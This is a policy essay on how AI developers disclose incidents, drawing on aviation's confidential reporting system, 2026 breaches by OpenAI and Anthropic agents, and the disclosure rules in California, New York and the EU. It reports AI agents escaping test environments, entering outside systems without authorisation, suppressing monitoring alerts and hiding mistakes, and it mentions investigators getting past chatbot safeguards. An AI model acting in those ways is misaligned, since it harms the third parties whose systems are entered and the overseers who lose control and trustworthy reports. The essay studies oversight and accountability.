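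Either doubling the penalty for concealment to 80 or halving the cost of a report would lower the threshold to 1/8. But a penalty for concealment only affects a company that knows about the accident. Suppose q is 0.3. A company that knows will report, because silence would cost it 12 on average. If it had never checked its records, it could honestly plead ignorance, and discovery might cost it only 15, or 4.5 on average, so it does better not to check. A heavier penalty for concealment wouldn't change that, but cutting the cost of a report below 4.5 would.

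### Aviation's answer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. The crew reported this to United, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Flying's *ASRS* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to someone else, so the space agency NASA runs the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

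1. The reporter sends NASA an account of what happened, with a detachable strip that carries the reporter's name.
2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise NASA returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy and deletes anything that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA then warns the FAA and others of urgent hazards, and regularly publishes its findings.

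The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn of a violation another way, such as from a radar record. In that case it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

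Boldmethod, a website for pilots, calls the system a huge success and says it has received over 1.5 million reports. The FAA says nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. This is good evidence that people trust the system enough to use it, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too.

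NASA (2021) has discussed applying the model to other fields. In AI it would mainly suit near misses. The most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved unauthorised entry to other people's computers, and a system like NASA's would not protect reports of these because it would treat them as accidents or possible crimes. But it could have covered earlier signs. In its August report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI describes agents communicating with each other in an unexpected way in May and causing an outage of an internal system in early July. A confidential report in May would have given other developers about two months to look for similar behaviour.

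Anonymity would also be harder to protect. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a rival could often guess which one had sent a report.

### Three breaches

The table gives the dates for the three best-documented cases of 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
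|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 9–13 July | By 21 July | By 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | 24 September, from the government |

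Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced the intrusion before anyone had publicly named OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office, which later sued OpenAI, writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

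Outsiders could check this case better than the others, so readers didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets. METR also published an independent investigation.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had reached the internet during tests with an outside security firm, Irregular, and had entered the systems of three real organisations. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed.

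This account is harder to check. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, and Irregular, which started its own investigation, had a reputation to protect because it had built the test environments. According to ANI, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, and that its latest model had stopped once it recognised it was on the internet. Both conclusions favour Anthropic. They may be right, but an independent evaluator with access to the test records could have made them more convincing.

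There is much less evidence about other developers. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on a small Ukrainian news site, says that Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened. Neither article says when the companies discovered the incidents or whether outsiders checked their accounts, so these cases can't show whether developers benefit from disclosing quickly.

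### Twelve weeks of silence in Australia

OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicines when it gained access to files on a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened in between, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

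OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed an address that the agency running the portal uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

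OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government wasn't in a hurry to publish either. On 18 September a minister's adviser noticed that OpenAI had just promised faster public reports and asked whether this breach would be in one. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could no longer help anyone attack it. Investigators still had to find out, though, whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. An organisation that suffers a breach may want to keep it quiet for the same reasons as the company that caused it.

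Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him explaining that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

Partial information can be wrong. In its first email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed login details, but SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* says that the model did download some. OpenAI also raised the number of affected Australian institutions from four to five on 4 October. But even if an early warning needs correcting, the recipient can still use it to close the security gap. The email also shows that a warning needs a suitable address to go to, which is the difficulty Greer raised about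 the planned channel between the United States and China.

### Did one report lead to another?

Anthropic says OpenAI's admission prompted the review it began two days later, on 23 July. This is the best evidence that one company's disclosure can help others. Without that admission, Anthropic might never have found the breaches, and two of the organisations might never have known that anyone had entered their systems.

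The Hugging Face breach also led OpenAI to search its own records, which is how it found the Medicare incident. Kwon agreed that the Australian agency might not have discovered the incident if OpenAI hadn't told it. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

Such searches are expensive. Anthropic found one breach for every 47,000 test runs it examined. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. Companies are unlikely to do this without a strong reason, and news that a competitor has found something can give them one.

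It is less clear why the news had this effect. Anthropic may have learned that a kind of accident could happen that it had thought unlikely. It may also have expected investigators to soon ask every developer the same question, and wanted to find the answer first. A search made for the second reason would be just as useful, but that motive depends on the fear of being caught, so it would weaken if governments lost interest. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, suspects other leading companies have had incidents they haven't detected or disclosed.

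Detection may be the larger problem, because a company can't report accidents its monitors miss. METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### Changes in practice

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. OpenAI went further after another agent escaped from a training run on September 20, pausing training and testing in which its most capable models use tools until it had stricter safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI detected that escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours.

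OpenAI also changed how it reports incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of models behaving in ways it hadn't intended, such as hiding mistakes. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it had discovered some of these cases on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

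Under the new framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a large investigation, for example because it affects outsiders | None |

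OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been in the last group (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The framework therefore sets no publication date for the incidents that matter most to other people. A complex investigation can't always finish on schedule, but OpenAI could publish a short first notice on schedule. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, which deals with part of this problem.

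### Inquiries and lawsuits

Two weeks after OpenAI's admission, 15 state attorneys general ordered it to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company for information at the end of September. On 16 November, California sued, asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities it named.

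Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In one, OpenAI said its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another AI company might well advise against publishing similar findings.

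But the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding too much. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 cases. The complaint also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that its work on the problem has been extensive and transparent. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

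Many headlines used the figure of 80, which is OpenAI's own count of cases, not a count of successful attacks. Suppose two developers each had 100 such incidents. One found 80, while the other searched carelessly and found 10. If both reported everything they found, the careless one would look eight times safer. Reports are a fair measure of safety only if readers also know how hard each company looked.

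The Australian government set up a task force and a forensic investigation, and began considering a law requiring companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome such a law.

There is less evidence of commercial losses. Financial Express mentions that OpenAI has delayed its plan to sell shares to the public, but gives no reason. The delay came after the breaches, but companies can postpone share sales for many other reasons.

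### Did the quicker company do better?

Within three days of finding the breaches, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and it told the public three days later. By mid-November, California had sued OpenAI but not Anthropic. However, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both companies.

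The cases were too different to show that Anthropic's speed protected it. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a mistake in setting up the tests, while OpenAI's agents found their own way out. The attack on Hugging Face also involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI had many more incidents to explain. Any of these differences could account for the lawsuit.

OpenAI's two breaches make a slightly better comparison, because the same company admitted one fairly quickly and the other slowly. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian government called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in admitting it. The delay probably made the reaction worse, though a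 foreign company's AI breaking into a government health site would have angered people anyway. OpenAI's faster admission about Hugging Face didn't prevent inquiries, but Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face said publicly that he saw no malicious intent.

Some of these admissions are also stronger signs of honesty than others. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was studying its records, so even a secretive company might have admitted its role in OpenAI's position. Anthropic could probably have kept its breaches secret, so its report is a stronger sign of honesty. The same is true of OpenAI's email to Australia, although it came late.

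OpenAI's late report led to an investigation and a public apology, and silence might well have led to neither, so a company that finds an old breach in its records may decide not to report it. The FAA's rule avoids some of this problem because a pilot's 10 days to report can start when the pilot becomes aware of the violation. A similar rule for AI would protect a company that searched its old records and promptly reported what it found. The FAA's 10 days can also start when the pilot should have become aware, and including this in an AI rule would make it harder for a company to benefit from not looking.

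## How much openness is best, and who should receive what?

A deadline sets when a company must report an accident, but somebody must also decide who receives the report and how detailed it is. Developers and governments face the same choice with every other kind of information about AI work, and no single level of openness suits all of it. Reddel lists eleven dimensions of openness, including when a developer releases something and how widely. Even with only three settings for each, there would be 177,147 possible policies. It is easier to ask whether one more disclosure, to a particular audience at a particular time, would do more good than harm.

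### The marginal rule

By this rule, a developer should disclose one more piece of information if

S + T > M + V + X.

The letters stand for expected gains and losses, so a small chance of great harm can outweigh a likely but modest benefit:

- S (safety) is the harm that other people can prevent because they have the information;
- T (trust) is the benefit of giving rivals and the public better reason to believe that the developer is careful;
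- M (misuse) is the harm that criminals or hostile governments could do with the information;
- V (speed) is the harm from dangerous systems arriving sooner, or from rivals cutting precautions to keep up;
- X (exposure) is the harm from revealing secrets and weaknesses, including lawsuits and lost business.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents can escape from a common kind of test environment. The table divides what the developer knows into three pieces, with invented values.

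| Piece of information | Gains (S + T) | Losses if public today | Losses if public after others have fixed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escape happened, and whom it affected | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The kind of weakness the agents used | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The exact steps they took | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |

Publishing the first two pieces today does 10 units of good and 5 of harm. Publishing all three does 11 units of good and 13 of harm. A developer that considered only full disclosure and silence would therefore choose silence, even though publishing the first two pieces does twice as much good as harm. Publishing the third piece, the exact steps, will do more good than harm once other developers have fixed the weakness.

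The rule has two complications. Information that is harmless alone can be dangerous when combined with other information, so a developer has to consider what is already public. A developer can also publish withheld information later but can't take back what it has published, which is a reason to wait if the losses are very uncertain and the gains would survive a delay.

A developer applying the rule for its own benefit would also disclose too little, because it bears most of the exposure while other companies and the public get most of the safety benefit. This is probably the best reason for lawmakers to require some disclosures.

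### Which terms can anyone estimate?

Exposure is the easiest term for a company to estimate, because it knows its own secrets and can ask its lawyers about the other risks. Researchers can estimate misuse for a specific item by comparing what people achieve with and without it. The safety gain sometimes becomes visible after disclosure, as when OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find three breaches of its own.

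Nobody has a reliable way to measure how openness affects trust or the speed of AI development, and it is uncertain even whether openness speeds development up or slows it down. Bostrom points out that a law or custom requiring every developer to share its ideas could make inventions less profitable, so companies might spend less on research. A general duty to publish technical work could therefore slow AI down, which people who fear a race would welcome. A single company that chose to share its ideas wouldn't reduce its rivals' incentives to invent, and would more plausibly speed up the whole field.

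A developer can still use the rule by working out how large the unknown terms would have to be to change the answer. If a disclosure prevents 6 units of harm and causes 2 through misuse and exposure, the harm from speed would have to exceed 4 plus whatever the developer gains in trust to change the answer. That seems unlikely for a description of a faulty test environment but could easily be true for a new training method.

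Disclosure can also improve later estimates. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report supports California's 2025 law, SB 53, partly because it produces evidence for writing better laws. That argument is sound, although some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' reports.

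### Four ways to disclose

Full publication works best when many people could use or check the information and few could do harm with it. It reaches developers whom nobody thought to warn, and it lets anyone notice when something is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control. Whether or not the allegation is right, outsiders could make it only because OpenAI had promised public documents. The main drawback of full publication is that the author can't choose the readers, so even the most dangerous ones get the whole document.

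A delayed or staged release is better when the danger will pass, as it does once programmers have fixed a weakness. But other people may make the same discovery during the delay. If attackers have a 2% chance each day of finding a weakness themselves, the chance that they find it is 45% over 30 days and 84% over 90 days. Companies that control the release date may also keep postponing it to avoid embarrassment. Fixing the date in advance, and requiring public reasons for any extension, would make that harder.

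Confidential reporting to a regulator or trusted intermediary suits sensitive information that the recipient can act on, such as the risks of a model that a company uses only internally. It can fail because the recipient lacks the skill, staff or independence to act on the report, and outsiders can't tell when this happens. It also does little to reassure a rival unless the recipient publishes some conclusion. A foreign rival may even be alarmed, because the developer's government learns about a powerful system while the rival's government does not.

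In a reciprocal exchange, each side keeps sharing as long as the other does. Suppose two developers can send each other a safety report every month. Each report harms the sender by 1 and benefits the recipient by 3. A developer that stops sending gets one more report from its rival, worth 3, and then nothing. If it keeps sending, it gains a net 2 this month and 2 in every later month that the exchange survives. If the chance of the exchange surviving another month is d, continuing is worth 2/(1 − d) on average. This is at least 3 if d is at least one third, so both developers can gain from continuing even if they expect the exchange to end fairly soon. If each report revealed enough to harm the sender by 2.7, d would have to be at least 0.9.

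The arrangement therefore works best between rivals who value each other's information about equally, expect to keep dealing with each other and can check that reports are true. The exchange may be most needed when one side thinks it is about to win, but it is likely to fail then because that side sees little value in continuing it.

A strict rule could also end the exchange by accident. If each side is late for an innocent reason in 5% of months, and any lateness ends the exchange permanently, the exchange has a 29% chance of lasting a year. A short grace period would prevent most of these failures.

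### Where lawmakers have drawn the lines

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all combine publication with confidential reporting. The two state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

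| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Since 2025, for companies that sign |
| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| For authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Much the same | Full framework and model reports; documentation on request; incident reports |
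| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What developers may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to explain what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can. The developer must keep the original for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. Reports about incidents and internal use are exempt from requests under California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will give legislators and the governor an annual summary of incidents, without company names.

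A company must publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model to customers. If it uses the model only internally, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The public could therefore know nothing about the company's most capable system, which is the one rivals in a race would care about most.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face breach fits that description, but a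 break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, which injured nobody, probably doesn't.

New York copied most of California's wording but gave its regulator more power. In the final text from the New York State Senate, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas a California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state. Penalties in New York can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the new office can also write rules requiring developers to publish more, including after an incident. Unlike New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

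The EU code relies more on regulators and less on the public. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that developers must give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks, and must normally provide, within 14 days, the information that companies building on their models need. The code recommends publishing that documentation but does not require it. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, according to Baker Botts' *EU Releases General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission applies the code's safety chapter only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

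The EU's approach protects secrets better and gives the regulator much more to examine. The American laws let rivals, journalists and campaigners compare a company's conduct with its published framework. That helps a government with few AI specialists. California gave the work to its emergency office and New York to its financial regulator, and both bodies have other main duties.

### California's proposals

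On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released AI safety recommendations that would give California's government much more information. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes them as a move from voluntary to mandatory standards. Outside bodies would test models throughout training, development and use. The state could limit AI systems that design their own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

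CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several changes to disclosure. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

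California would also license auditors, and the experts suggested that officials might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that let them in. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, because a company couldn't replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would give regulators unredacted findings.

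These ideas partly revive SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records that the bill would have let the attorney general see unredacted audit reports while exempting those reports from public records requests. The new recommendations aren't binding, and legislators could not propose bills based on them until 7 December. If adopted, they would make it harder to hide a danger from the state, but they would reassure rival companies only if the state or its auditors also published some of what they learned.

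### A new safety method

A developer should usually publish a new safety method in full, because a private exchange could miss the developers that most need it. It should first check whether the method also makes models more capable. If the gain is large, the developer could instead offer the method to selected developers in return for their own safety work or a promise of restraint.

Such a check measures only what the method does now. Training from human feedback began partly as safety work and later helped make chatbots a commercial success. The possibility of such later uses is a serious objection to publishing early theoretical ideas. It is a weaker objection to publishing a finished method that fixes a known problem, because secrecy would leave other systems with that problem today to avoid a harm that may never happen.

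### A capability score

Suppose a company's unreleased model scores 71% on a test of how well it can do AI research on its own. The company should give the exact score to an external evaluator or regulator. The evaluator should then publish a broad band, such as 60–80%, on a fixed schedule, so that rivals can see whether anyone is suddenly pulling ahead. A band gives rivals less reason to react to a difference of one or two points, and the evaluator's involvement makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its results.

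But a band can also hide cheating. If it covers six months of progress, a company that has promised to slow down could gain almost six months before outsiders noticed. Narrower bands would reduce that problem but give close rivals more reason to panic. The evaluator could instead monitor the exact score and publish a warning if it rose faster than the company had promised. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, which is easier for two American companies than for the United States and China.

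### Dangerous test questions

Developers test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by asking it detailed questions and comparing its answers with those of experts. Only vetted evaluators should have these questions and answers. Publishing them could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers from the internet, which would ruin the test. The public can still learn what the test covers, how many questions it has, how evaluators score it and what the results were.

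The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, recently did something similar when it published findings from tests of AI safeguards but withheld its prompts and methods. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in covert tests, GAO investigators got round the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Two systems helped to plan an attack with explosives, and the other two helped to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each gave usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO didn't say in the detailed results which system had done what.

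Readers could still learn about important limits. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparing the systems. But OpenAI asked which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT, since the investigators had also used other sources and their own experience. Readers can't answer that question without the withheld material. The main drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't find mistakes like the scoring flaw that researchers found in R-Judge. A second vetted team with full access could check the work and publish its opinion, though the public would have to trust that team as well.

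### A serious accident

After a serious accident, the developer should warn the people affected at once, even if it knows little. It should report to the regulator within two or three days and send other developers enough detail to check their own systems. It should then publish a short notice by a fixed date. It can withhold the exact method of attack until others have fixed the weakness. An independent investigator should publish the full account.

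The strongest objection to quick publication is that it could make companies less willing to look for accidents. A regulator could reduce this problem by lowering penalties for companies that report promptly and by checking how thoroughly companies search. Keeping every accident confidential would protect companies better, but the Medicare case suggests that companies and their victims may then stay silent for longer than is best for safety.

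### The case for far more openness

An AI accident may harm people who never agreed to the risk, so there is a strong democratic argument for telling the public what companies are building and how dangerous it may be. People can't judge a law or vote for a stricter one if only companies and a few officials know the facts.

Openness can also limit the concentration of power. A company or government with AI far ahead of everyone else's could use it to dominate markets, influence elections or seize control by force. This would be easier if nobody outside knew what the system could do or who gave it orders. Bostrom writes that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Confidential reporting doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since the officials who receive the reports gain an advantage over legislators, courts and political opponents.

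This argument supports some kinds of openness much more than others. Publishing the code of a powerful system may not spread power very far, because only organisations with huge data centres can make full use of it. Publishing the code could also give dangerous abilities to many people at once. Publishing a company's goals, how it uses its models internally and who can overrule its chief executive gives outsiders a way to object without giving them the system. Reddel, who wants little openness about science and code, recommends maximum openness about organisational goals, ethics boards and safety techniques. Current laws require much less openness than this about models that companies use only internally.

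### The case for far less

People who want more secrecy worry most about theft and rival states. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. If a developer publishes how its systems work, rivals don't need to steal that information. A democracy whose companies publish freely may get nothing in return from a government that controls what its own companies release. Spies can also use detailed scores to decide which model is most worth stealing.

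These are strong reasons to protect the model itself, the details of its training and the design of data centres, none of which the three sets of rules require companies to publish. The same concerns give less reason to hide accidents, safety frameworks or a broad account of the risks, because a rival can do little with that information except prepare for the same dangers. Secrecy can also draw attention, as it did when Flyorov noticed that physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

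The risk of theft can even be a reason to publish safety methods. A thief who copies a model may not get the monitoring and other safeguards its developer built around it, so the model could be more dangerous in the thief's hands than in the developer's. Published safety methods would give the thief at least some chance of controlling it.
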